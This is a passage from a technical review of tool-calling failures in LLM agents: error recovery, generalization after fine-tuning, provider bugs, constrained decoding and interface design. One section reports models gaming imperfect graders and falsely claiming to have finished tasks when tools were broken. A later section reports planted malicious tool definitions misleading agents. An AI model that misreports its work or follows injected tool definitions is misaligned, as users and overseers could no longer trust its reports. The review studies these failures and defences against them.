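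GPT-5.5 completed more turns because it usually called several groups, including the working one. This is reliable but wasteful, and Ye's main score penalizes it. If *s*<sub>k</sub> is the share of calls that go to the working group after change *k*, the score is

$$\Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

An agent that always calls one working and one broken tool scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, even if it completes every turn. A low score therefore doesn't always mean the agent failed to adapt.

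In a further test, Ye instructed the agents to stay with the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed. Without this instruction, GPT-5.5 missed the change on 18% of turns when a new group started working, and DeepSeek missed it on 36%. With the instruction, both rates fell to zero, so these two models could adapt but didn't do so reliably on their own. The instruction reduced Gemini's rate only from 61% to 52%, and MiMo's rose from 34% to 44%.

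A more informative error message made little difference. Replacing the failure mark with a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable did not lead GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek to direct more of their calls to the group of tools that worked. The test included only five runs with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek, and the word "temporarily" may have encouraged the models to keep trying the same tool.

### What explains the poor recovery?

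One explanation is that tools nearly always work in the training examples. The most direct evidence comes from Lv and colleagues, whose small model largely stopped responding to error messages after supervised fine-tuning on sessions without failures. Commercial models may have seen more failures in training.

This explanation is less certain for silent failures, because a model that weighed the evidence properly would reject a negative share price even if faults were rare in training. More plausibly, training gave the model little reason to check outputs at all, but none of these studies tests that directly.

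Rewards may also be to blame. In Lv and colleagues' RL training, a model never gained by admitting failure. OpenAI similarly states in its GPT-5 safety report that RL can teach models to trick imperfect graders. Its earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't.

While training GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. The test also closely resembles the training. On AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

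A third explanation is that models are generally poor at doubting what they read. Nearly all of the 30 failures audited in *AgentPerturb* showed no sign of doubt, and models scored low on altered outputs in ToolRobustBench. Both results fit this explanation, but neither shows what causes the weakness. The effect of ToolMaze's warning suggests that part of the problem is that models don't check for errors they could recognize.

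Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested what happens when a program checks tool outputs for the agent. They used 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults, and every agent had the prompt that warns about failures. The program compared each output with patterns from clean runs, such as prices always being positive. If an output broke a pattern, the program added a notice that described the problem and listed tools the agent could use to recover. The agent could ignore the notice.

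Across four models, the notices raised the success rate from 10.9% to 28.1%, so the agents had failed partly because they didn't notice the fault. Even with the notices, they still failed most of the tasks. Extra reasoning didn't have the same effect. Without notices, two DeepSeek models together solved 27 of 160 tasks, whether or not they had 8,192 tokens for reasoning.

In a separate test with the same two models, a notice without the list of tools had no measurable benefit, and restoring the list raised success by 11.4 points. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared only 114 pairs of runs, so they could have missed a small benefit from the notice alone. Still, the result suggests that these agents needed help choosing the next step as well as detecting the fault. That would also fit the agents in Ye's test, which could see that their calls had failed but still didn't try the group that worked.

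## Which tool-calling failures are failures of generalization?

Only some tool-calling failures are clearly failures to generalize. The evidence is strongest for small open models that, after training on one set of tools, handled an altered set worse than they had before training. For commercial models, unfamiliarity is often a plausible explanation, but outsiders can't check it. Several of the largest drops in performance have better explanations, such as long chains of dependent calls or requests that leave out information.

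### From a drop in accuracy to its cause

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks with `create_event` and 60% after a developer renames the tool. The conclusion that it failed to generalize depends on five premises:

- The drop isn't due to chance.
- The agent still has what it needs to solve the altered tasks.
- Nothing else changed, such as the grader or the software that runs the model.
- The altered tool is less familiar to the model than the original.
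- The altered tasks would be no harder for a model that knew both tools equally well.

The argument is weakest where it needs the altered task to be less familiar but no harder, because most changes affect both.

Outsiders can't inspect how a closed model was trained, so they can only infer which tools are unfamiliar to it. The reasoning is circular if an observer infers that a tool is unfamiliar because the model handles it badly, then explains the bad handling by the unfamiliarity.

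### Small errors over many steps

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair a mistake, the chance of completing *n* steps is

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

An agent that is 98% reliable per step completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time. If a change to the tools lowers its reliability to 97%, it completes the task about 22% of the time, which is 40% fewer successes. A change can also lower the completion rate by adding steps. At 98% reliability, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 60 lowers the completion rate from 36% to 30%, although the agent handles each step as well as before.

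The formula is only a rough guide because real agents can correct some of their errors, and some errors make others more likely. Still, a review by Albayaydh and colleagues found that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. Compounding can't lower the success rate if the altered task has the same number of steps and each is as reliable as before, but it can make a minor weakness look like a major one. It explains little in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which involve a single call.

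### Long chains of new functions

Long tasks also require the agent to keep track of intermediate results. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) measured this with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates new functions for every test, so no model can have seen them in training.

The program first draws a graph in which each point is a function and each arrow leads from one function to another that needs its output. The model never sees this graph. It gets a list of functions, one or more starting values and the name of the value it has to find. The functions have made-up names, and their descriptions give only the types of their inputs and outputs:

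```
func_yep:  type_uxe, subtype_muw  →  type_beo, subtype_dej
func_ayj:  type_beo, subtype_dej  →  type_wdc, subtype_uqq
```

The model has to work out that `func_ayj` accepts what `func_yep` produces. The values are three-digit numbers. If the model passes a wrong number to a function, it gets another wrong number back instead of an error message, so one mistake can spoil the rest of the task.

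Maekawa and colleagues varied three sources of difficulty. A task needed 5, 10 or 20 functions, and the longest chain of dependencies between them was short or long. The list of available functions also included up to 40 unneeded ones, which either accepted the output of a needed function ("connected") or were unrelated to the solution. Each model was given 200 tasks that needed 5 functions, 450 that needed 10 and 500 that needed 20.

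| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All of these models have successors, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. If every call were equally reliable, doubling the number of calls would square the success rate. GPT-5's 38.2% with ten functions squared is 14.6%, close to its actual 15.0% with 20. But its 72.5% squared is 52.6%, well above the 38.2% it achieved with ten, so compounding doesn't explain the whole decline.

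The length of the dependency chain explains some of the rest. When nine functions fed directly into the tenth, GPT-5 solved almost 90% of the tasks. When tasks still needed ten calls but the longest chain had between four and eight links, it solved fewer than 30%. Connected distractors also lowered most models' performance more than unconnected ones did.

Of the 6,054 faulty calls in GPT-5's logs, 79.6% used a value that the model hadn't yet obtained, and 20.4% used a wrong value. Practically none named a nonexistent function or had the wrong number of arguments. In one failed run, GPT-5 had already obtained the correct input from one function but used the output of an irrelevant function instead.

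Maekawa and colleagues then tested a simple fix. After each call, the tool returned its own result together with every value the model had already obtained, including wrong ones. On 80 five-function tasks with connected distractors or no distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The reminder contained no new information, so GPT-5 must have failed many of the tasks because it lost track of values it already had. Most other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

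*When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*, Megagon Labs' summary of its own study, describes these results as brittleness. The results are weak evidence of a generalization failure, because the functions were just as new in the easy tasks as in the hard ones, and GPT-5 could evidently use them when the task was short. But long chains of dependent calls may be rare in training, so unfamiliarity could still contribute to the decline.

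### One model, several providers

Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights, and mistakes in the software that runs it can look like mistakes by the model. In November 2025, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, sent the same 4,000 requests to its own service and to other providers. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists how many of the resulting calls satisfied their schemas. Some of the results for one version of the model were:

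| Provider or software | Calls attempted | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.7% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 901 | 72.5% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |

Moonshot AI also measured how closely the providers agreed with its own service on when to call a tool. Its service scored about 84% when compared with itself, because the model's output is partly random. Nebius scored 50.6% and Groq scored 69.5%, even though all of Groq's calls were valid.

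vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tracked down some of the causes. vLLM, which is open-source software for running models, initially produced only 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot AI's service. The main fault was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. Without it, nothing in the prompt showed that the model's turn had begun, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text. A second fault turned empty messages in the history into stray code.

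The third fault involved the IDs of earlier calls. Kimi K2 expects these in a certain format, but histories from other systems sometimes use a different one. When the model copied the different format, vLLM crashed while reading the ID and discarded a valid call. Moonshot AI's own service avoids this by rewriting the old IDs first.

After the repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls. Most of the remaining gap came from the model calling tools that appeared in the history but not in the current list, rather than from corrupted calls. Moonshot AI's service blocks calls to unlisted tools during generation, so the perfect scores in the table partly measure this safeguard, which can hide a weakness of the model. Software faults can also make a model look weaker than it is.

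Providers also differ when they serve models other than Kimi, and on tasks other than tool calling. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on harder tasks can differ by tens of percentage points between providers, and that price doesn't predict which provider is better. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name isn't enough to identify what a user is running. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd benchmark scores to wrong settings for the randomness of the output.

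A fault that is always present lowers scores on both the clean and the altered inputs, so it can't easily explain a drop between them. But changing the input can trigger a fault that was harmless before. For example, a test that gave Kimi K2 a history from another system could have recorded a large drop on vLLM and none on Moonshot AI's service. Zheng and colleagues accessed their models through different providers and acknowledge that this may have affected their comparisons.

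### Unclear requests

Sometimes an agent fails because the request is unclear, even though its tools haven't changed. In *AgentPerturb*, for example, some requests lacked information that the agent had to ask for. An agent that never asks will fail on these requests however well it knows the tools. Its training may have given it little practice at asking, but the test can't show that.

Zheng and colleagues found that 89.9% of failures after vague, distracting or contradictory requests began with the wrong choice of tool. When they told GPT-5.4 mini to reason step by step about the arguments, it solved 21 of 30 tasks, the same number as without the instruction. This fits their diagnosis that bad arguments often resulted from choosing the wrong tool. But knowing where a call went wrong isn't enough to tell why. If a request contradicts itself, an agent may choose the "wrong" tool because it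 interpreted the request in a reasonable way.

### Comparing a trained model with its earlier self

The most informative test compares a model's scores with the original and altered tools, before and after training. If the untrained model does equally well with both, the altered tools probably aren't harder. If training then raises the score with the original tools but lowers it with the altered ones, the training probably caused the drop.

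Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison across 16 environments in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. They renamed the actions an agent could take, once with synonyms and once with meaningless symbols, but kept detailed descriptions of what each action did. The table shows results in the ALFWorld household environment for four models before and after SFT on recorded sessions. The scores for renamed actions are averages over the two versions.

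| Model | Before SFT: original names | Before SFT: renamed | After SFT: original names | After SFT: renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5% | 26.0% | 46.0% | 22.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5% | 6.0% | 30.5% | 7.5% |

Renaming the actions made little difference before training. After training, three of the four models did worse with the renamed actions than they had before training. The trained agents often kept using the old names, such as `go to` instead of `navigate to`, even after repeated messages that the action was invalid. The untrained models almost never did this.

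The effect wasn't universal. In WebShop, SFT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 10.8% to 86.4% with the original names, and the trained model still scored 82.6% with new ones. Models that Gu and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned weren't always stable either. GPT-5 mini's WebShop score fell from 21.9% to about 7% with new names.

A low score after training is evidence of a generalization failure only where training helped with the original tools. In a maze game, SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 80% to 16% even with the original names, so training had harmed something more general than the model's ability to read new names.

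Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for every action at once. Either name worked, so neither was harder to use. For each of *K* tasks, they counted how often the agent used the old name and the new one, and combined the counts as

$$\text{IR}=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n^{\text{old}}_k+1}{n^{\text{new}}_k+1}\right)$$

If an agent uses the old name seven times and the new one once in a task, adding one to each count gives a ratio of 8/2, or 4. The score is the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks, and a score of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, the untrained models that Gu and colleagues tested scored between 0.96 and 1.23. One agent trained from Llama 2 scored 15.5, so it used the old names almost exclusively.

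This measure misses some cases. The same Llama 2 agent had no preference between old and new names in WebShop, yet its score there fell from 61.2% to about 4% when only the new names remained. A habit of choosing certain names therefore can't be the only cause of such drops.

Training can hurt generalization early on. Early in Qwen3-8B's training on database tasks, its score with the original names rose while its score with new names fell. The score with new names later recovered.

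Not every kind of training has this effect. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, SFT with LoRA never made performance worse. GRPO had a modest advantage on other datasets. Those datasets didn't use altered copies of the training tools, though, so testing on them could have missed the losses that Gu and colleagues found.

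### Giving back a familiar interface

If unfamiliarity caused a failure, a familiar way of presenting the same tool should fix it. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 mini on 30 tasks with altered tool definitions. When they added an explicit alias next to each changed name, the model succeeded on all 30 tasks, up from 21.

This shows that the model could do the tasks, but not that it succeeded because the names were familiar. An alias such as `get_weather` also indicates what the tool is for, which the altered name may not have done. A stricter test would compare two equally informative names, only one of which is common in training data.

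Lee and colleagues' method comes closer, because it uses names that the model itself tends to produce. But renaming the tools alone raised Llama3.2-3B's rate of correct choices on RoTBench only from 56.2% to 57.1%. Renaming the parameters too raised it to 62.9%. That gain is a handful of requests, and the new names may also be clearer.

Strict mode stopped Claude from inventing fields in Pi by blocking invalid output, which would have worked whatever had caused Claude to invent them.

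### Changes that training left out

A further test is to train a model on some changes and hold others back. If the changes are equally hard, unfamiliarity predicts that the model will do worse on those it hasn't seen. Lv and colleagues' experiments with different SFT data show this pattern:

| Sessions in the SFT data | Share of clean score lost when an error names a replacement tool | Refusals when no tool can do the job |
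|---|---|---|
| Only successful ones | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Also some that recover from unexpected outputs | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Also some that end in a justified refusal | 36.5% | 99.2% |

Each addition mostly fixed the failure it addressed and did little to fix the other. Evidently, the model could produce both responses but had lacked examples of them.

Zhou and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RL on reworded requests, extra tools and misleading tool descriptions, but deliberately left out failed calls. Compared with a model trained on clean data, it closed about 27% of the gap between clean and altered scores, both for extra tools and for the failed calls it hadn't practiced. They suspect that it learned to keep trying. The trouble with failed calls therefore came at least partly from too little general persistence rather than from missing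 practice with particular errors.

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) also found that an agent trained to take the same action under different tool names and descriptions lost less performance on all three groups of held-out changes than an agent with ordinary training on several interfaces. If varied training reduces the loss without making the task easier, the task's difficulty wasn't the only cause.

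Other failures have not yet been tested this way. According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), RL agents trained in ALFWorld mostly ignore messages that an action failed. Either they can't interpret these messages properly or they never encountered them in training. The paper proposes fine-tuning an agent on altered games to find out which explanation is correct.

### What people can show

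If people solve the altered tasks easily, as they did in RoTBench, that is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, and they are probably fair. It is weaker evidence that the altered tasks are no harder for the model than the originals, because a task can be easy for people and hard for a language model for reasons unrelated to training on particular tools.

### Sorting the main findings

In this table, "unsupported" means that the evidence doesn't favor a generalization failure over other causes, not that it rules one out.

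| Finding | Generalization failure? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small models do worse with renamed or regrouped tools after training on one version | Well supported | Untrained versions often did as well with the altered tools, or better |
| Llama models choose familiar names over the right tool | Well supported | Errors rose with the strength of the habit, though the same requests were easy under the expected names |
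| Lv and colleagues' SFT model ignores error messages | Well supported | The untrained model responded to them, and suitable examples restored the skill |
| GPT-6.1 Sol chooses wrong tools after a renaming | Plausible | The pattern matches the open models', but its training data are unknown |
| Claude adds invented fields in Pi | Plausible | Older Claude models used the same tool correctly, but nobody has tested the cause |
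| Agents fail when the order of the tools is reversed | Plausible | Trained models lost about half their successes, but the untrained one also lost a third |
| Agents accept wrong outputs without checking | Plausible | A warning helped, but no study isolated the effect of training |
| Agents fail when a request lacks information | Unsupported | The tools didn't change, and the agent had to ask |
| Agents choose badly between tools with different costs or speeds | Unsupported | The change adds a comparison to the task |
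| Agents fail on long chains of calls | Unsupported | The functions were equally new in short chains |

The verdicts apply only to the models in each study. The well-supported cases mostly involve models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers can train these themselves and compare them before and after training. A commercial model might fail in the same way for the same reason, but a similar error rate wouldn't prove that the cause is the same.

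A benchmark's overall loss doesn't belong in any one row, because it combines several kinds of change.

### The dispute over new tools

Researchers and developers disagree about how far models can adapt to new tools. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Ronacher expected models to adapt to almost any tool given good instructions. After the Pi errors, he now worries that if models are trained in one dominant harness, developers of every other harness will have to copy its quirks.

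Gu and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches agents something about what their actions do, but also teaches them shortcuts tied to particular names. The results in WebShop and ALFWorld support this view, since most of Qwen3-8B's gains carried over in one and none did in the other. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* gives more reason for optimism, at least about training that changes fewer parameters.

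Zheng and colleagues compare models with people directly and find a gap in how well each recovers answers from incomplete outputs. That gap is too indirect to show that models generalize much worse than people, because the test measures how well someone copes with a damaged result, not how much skill carries over from one tool to another. A fair comparison would give people long practice with one set of tools, then change the tools and measure how much skill they kept. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor RoTBench reports such a comparison.

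## How far can the interface prevent errors?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its interface, meaning the tool definitions and the harness. Such changes can eliminate nearly all malformed calls and prevent many wrong choices of tool, but none guarantees that a valid call does what the user asked. Most make the task more familiar or leave the model less to do, but they don't make the model better at handling unfamiliar tools.

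### Constrained decoding, token by token

The strongest guarantee comes from constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens while the model writes. In the edit tool of the coding agent Pi, where Claude kept inventing fields, the model might just have closed the quotation marks around the new text:

```
{"oldText": "retries = 3", "newText": "retries = 5"
```

In ordinary JSON, the next character could be a closing brace or a comma followed by another field. But Pi's schema has only these two fields, and the model has already written both, so only `}` is valid. If the model gives `}` a probability of 0.8 and the comma 0.2, the decoder sets the comma to zero and rescales what remains:

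$$P_C(s_t\mid s_{<t})=\frac{P(s_t\mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in V_C]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{s\in V_C}P(s\mid s_{<t})$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the next token, *s*<sub><t</sub> is the text so far, and *V*<sub>C</sub> is the set of tokens that the schema allows at this point. The only allowed token had a probability of 0.8, so its new probability is 0.8/0.8, or 1. The model can't write the comma and continue to `requireUnique`, whatever raised the comma's probability. This is why strict mode stopped the errors in Ronacher's runs.

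OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the API makes a model's output follow a schema. The server converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text is valid. After every token, it works out which tokens the rules allow next and blocks the others. OpenAI had also trained the then-current version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas. Training alone got the model to 93% on the company's benchmark, and blocking invalid tokens as well raised that to 100%.

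### Valid calls that are still wrong

According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, strict mode guarantees that Claude names a tool on the list and that the arguments match that tool's schema. If a booking tool takes a whole number of passengers, Claude can write `2` but not `"two"`. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists a few exceptions. Claude may refuse the request, reach its token limit halfway through, or capitalize a listed value differently from the schema.

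Wrong values can still pass, such as two passengers when three are traveling, because the decoder has no way to check them. Anthropic's version also doesn't support minimum and maximum values, so a developer can't use a simple limit to rule out a 3,000-minute appointment.

The number of failures strict mode would prevent therefore depends on which kinds of failure are common. Zheng and colleagues found few schema violations in ToolRobustBench, and 89.1% of the failures with altered tool definitions came from choosing the wrong tool.

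Preventing a model from calling nonexistent tools can hide an error. For example, a model might give 90% of its probability to a familiar name that isn't on the list, 6% to a listed but wrong tool, and 4% to the right one. Without a constraint, the harness usually rejects the call, and the error message gives the model another chance. If the model can only generate listed names, and the names begin with different tokens, it calls the wrong tool 60% of the time and gets no such message.

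### Limits on schemas

Providers restrict the schemas they will enforce because a complicated schema produces a very large grammar. Anthropic allows up to 20 strict tools per request. Together, those tools can have at most 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept several types. Each optional parameter can be present or absent, so 24 of them allow about 16.8 million combinations. Anthropic also stops compiling a grammar after 180 seconds.

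OpenAI's current limits are looser in most respects. *Structured Outputs* allows up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 listed values in a schema. Every field must be required, but a developer can imitate an optional one by letting the model fill in an empty value.

Under Anthropic's limits, an agent with hundreds of tools can't make all of them strict, and the company advises developers to reserve the setting for tools where a violation would cause real problems. Ronacher found that Claude Code doesn't use strict mode, and he suspects these limits are the reason.

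### Do constraints make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether a constraint lowers the quality of what the model writes. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't if the prompt, the reasoning and the required format stay the same. For a correct answer *Y* in that format,

$$P_C(Y)=\frac{P(Y)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ P(Y)$$

Each *Z*<sub>t</sub> is at most 1, so dividing by them never lowers the probability. If a model writes the correct call 72% of the time but gives 10% of its probability to forbidden tokens at one step, the constraint raises the 72% to 0.72/0.9, or 80%.

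Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models on mathematics and letter puzzles, not on tool calls. When prompts and formats were matched, constrained generation did at least as well as free generation. For example, with constraints, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy at extracting a final answer from the same reasoning rose from 86.8% to 89.9%. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that models did best on 100 JSON tasks when the decoder enforced each task's schema, and worst with no constraint.

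The proof counts an answer only if it is in the required format, so it doesn't cover models that would have answered correctly in another format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Merely asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. If the prompts were otherwise identical, many of Llama's correct answers must have broken the grammar when it wasn't enforced, perhaps because the model wrote out its working first.

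*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports an even larger loss on actual tool arguments. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned meeting requests into calendar entries, and its accuracy on 200 entries fell from 91.5% with JSON instructions only in the prompt to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. In one failure, the model entered a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes but got everything else right.

However, blocking invalid tokens can't explain this drop by itself. The constraint never lowers the probability of a valid output, so it can change accuracy by no more than the share of invalid outputs it removes. All 200 unconstrained entries were already valid, so that share is very small. Either something else differed, such as the prompt, or the decoder enforced more than the validity check required, such as a fixed order of fields. The errors also look like the result of a specific fault, because 102 of the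 104 failures had a wrong duration and no other mistake.

Ray recommends letting a model reason freely and applying the constraint only to the final answer. His calendar test doesn't directly support this, because its "delayed" version repackaged the 91.5% of entries that were already correct. But the advice fits Nguyen and colleagues' results, and Anthropic's JSON outputs work this way, since the grammar doesn't constrain Claude's reasoning.

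Constraining small models to valid output may also help less than the rise in validity suggests. In Ray's main test, constraining the output format of three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were both valid and correct barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

### Repairs aimed at the right stage

A developer should find out where a call goes wrong before changing the interface, as two repair trials by Zheng and colleagues with GPT-5.4 mini show. Adding aliases for altered names fixed every failure, but instructing the model to reason about the arguments of unclear requests made no difference, because the calls were going wrong at a different stage.

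The alias result is too large to be chance, since nine tasks went from failure to success and none went the other way. But the 30 tasks in that trial seem unusually hard. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 85.6% of all tasks with altered definitions, compared with 70% of these 30 before the repair, so aliases would probably help less across the whole benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues also found that 71 of 98 failures would have become successes if someone had corrected the output at the stage they identified as the cause. Correcting one error was never enough when a failure involved several independent errors.

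### Examples and longer instructions

OpenAI recommends adding examples to the instructions when a model fills in wrong values. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with one and three worked examples on NESTFUL, a benchmark where the output of one call becomes the input of the next. With three examples instead of one, the share of tasks with every call correct rose from 9% to 29% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6% to 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 40% to 42% for GPT-5.4. The extra examples helped most where the model had more to learn about the expected format, although GPT-4o, at 28%, gained nothing.

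More instructions aren't always better. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave six models the same 24 file-editing and question-answering tasks with three prompts. The light prompt contained only a role and the task. The balanced one added a four-step procedure and a list of permitted files. The strict one had six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the work. "Strict" here refers to the prompt's wording, not to constrained decoding.

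| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma4 2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |

Each model attempted each task once per prompt, so one task is worth about four points. Cho concludes that the larger Qwen model does best with the strict prompt, but for that model the strict prompt beat the light prompt by only one task. The changes for Gemini and the smallest Qwen are too large to dismiss as a one-task difference.

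All 18 of Gemini's failures with the two longer prompts were format errors, and the model still completed every task that involved only editing or repairing a file. Cho suspects that the long procedure led it to describe its work instead of writing the required JSON. Constrained decoding could have prevented most of these failures, so a developer might do better to enforce the format in software and keep the instructions short.

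### Showing fewer tools at once

A long list of tools gives the model more chances to choose badly. Jin and colleagues cite evaluations in which accuracy fell by 7% to 85% as the tool definitions grew from 8,000 to 120,000 tokens. The wide range suggests the loss depends heavily on the model and on how similar the tools are.

With tool search, the harness shows the model only the few tool definitions that a search returns for the request or for the model's own query. The search can also miss the right tool. If it finds the right tool 95% of the time and the model then chooses it 90% of the time, the agent gets the right tool 85.5% of the time. A model that could choose correctly from the full list 88% of the time would do better without the search.

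A short tool list also makes it easier to stay within Anthropic's limit of 20 strict tools, though changing the list may require the server to compile a new grammar. Familiar names can still mislead models when the list is short. They misled every model in Qi and colleagues' tests, even though the lists had at most ten tools.

### Tools that take requests in plain English

Jin and colleagues' own system, HEART, combines search with a more radical change. Its main agents write requests in plain English, such as "book the dentist for Friday at three, half an hour", and never fill in a schema. A second model turns each request into arguments. Its prompt contains only one tool's schema, so it doesn't have to choose among tools.

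A planner breaks the user's request into steps, and a router finds the values for each step and calls the tool. A verifier then checks the result. If something is wrong, the verifier describes the problem and the planner tries again, up to three times. One 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, fills all three roles, and the repository it searches holds 25,519 tools.

The table compares HEART with the best of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on each measure. All three now have successors.

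| Benchmark | HEART | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, average pass rate | 75.1% | 73.4% |
| NESTFUL, every call correct (one example) | 44% | 40% |
| τ²-bench, average pass^1 | 72% | 69% |
| τ²-bench, average pass^4 | 62% | 48% |
| ACEBench, overall | 86.9% | 86.0% |
| BFCL, memory tasks | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| 50 everyday tasks, such as booking travel | 84% | 24% |

This small model matches much larger ones. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, HEART used three times as many tokens as Claude but cost about a seventh as much. The large lead on everyday tasks, however, may have little to do with schemas. According to Jin and colleagues, the commercial models found suitable options but failed to act on them.

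When Jin and colleagues removed the repository and the plain-English tools from HEART, its ToolBench score fell from 75.1% to 16.1%. They credit the plain-English interface, but this test also removed the search, so the small model may have struggled with the number of tools, their format or both. Checking and retrying also contributed a lot, since the score fell to 47.6% without the verifier.

HEART also resisted attackers who planted a malicious tool definition, which misled the commercial models in 66% to 82% of attempts. Jin and colleagues attribute HEART's resistance to keeping schemas out of the main agent's prompt. But the model behind each tool still reads its schema, so the protection also depends on keeping malicious entries out of the repository.

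None of these tests altered a tool and compared the scores before and after, so they don't measure brittleness. If a provider renames `start` to `date`, the change won't affect the planner and router, but the model behind the calendar tool still has to read the new schema correctly.

### Writing code instead of calls

Another approach is to let the model write a short program that calls the tools as functions:

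```
slots = find_free_slots(day="2026-12-11", minutes=30)
create_event(title="Dentist", start=slots[0], minutes=30)
```

With ordinary calls, the model would request the free slots, read the result, and copy one of the times into a second call. Here the variable `slots` carries the value from one tool to the next.

Supporters of this approach argue that models should make fewer mistakes in Python than in a provider's special tool-call format, because they have seen far more code than tool calls. Public code makes up a large part of the text used in pretraining, while models learn tool-call formats mostly in post-training, from a smaller range of examples.

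The argument is plausible for the syntax but weaker for the tools themselves. `cal_add_v2` is as unfamiliar in Python as in JSON, and a model used to `create_event` may write that name in either. The argument is stronger for programs that use standard shell commands, because models have seen those commands many times in training. The gap in experience has probably also narrowed as developers have trained models on more tool calls.

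Like Can Bölük's new edit format, code may help mainly because the model has less to copy, rather than because code is familiar. Variables would work much like the reminders of known values that helped GPT-5 in Maekawa and colleagues' tests, and a program that uses a variable before assigning it stops with an error.

Comparisons between existing harnesses can't show how much the format of a tool call matters, because the harnesses differ in too many other ways. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) includes one harness that runs shell commands written by the model and four that use structured calls, but each has its own instructions, tools and rules for when to stop. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a test of robot control, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 35% of 60 tasks when it moved the robot through direct tool calls and 67% in a different harness. A fair test of code would keep the tools, descriptions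 and instructions the same and change only how the model writes the call.

Bad tool outputs are also more likely to go unnoticed when an agent calls tools through code instead of making separate calls. If a price tool returns −$50, a program can pass that number to the currency converter before the model reads it. Agents often miss such errors even when they read every output, but a program that doesn't check for them removes one of the few chances to catch them.

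### Cure or accommodation?

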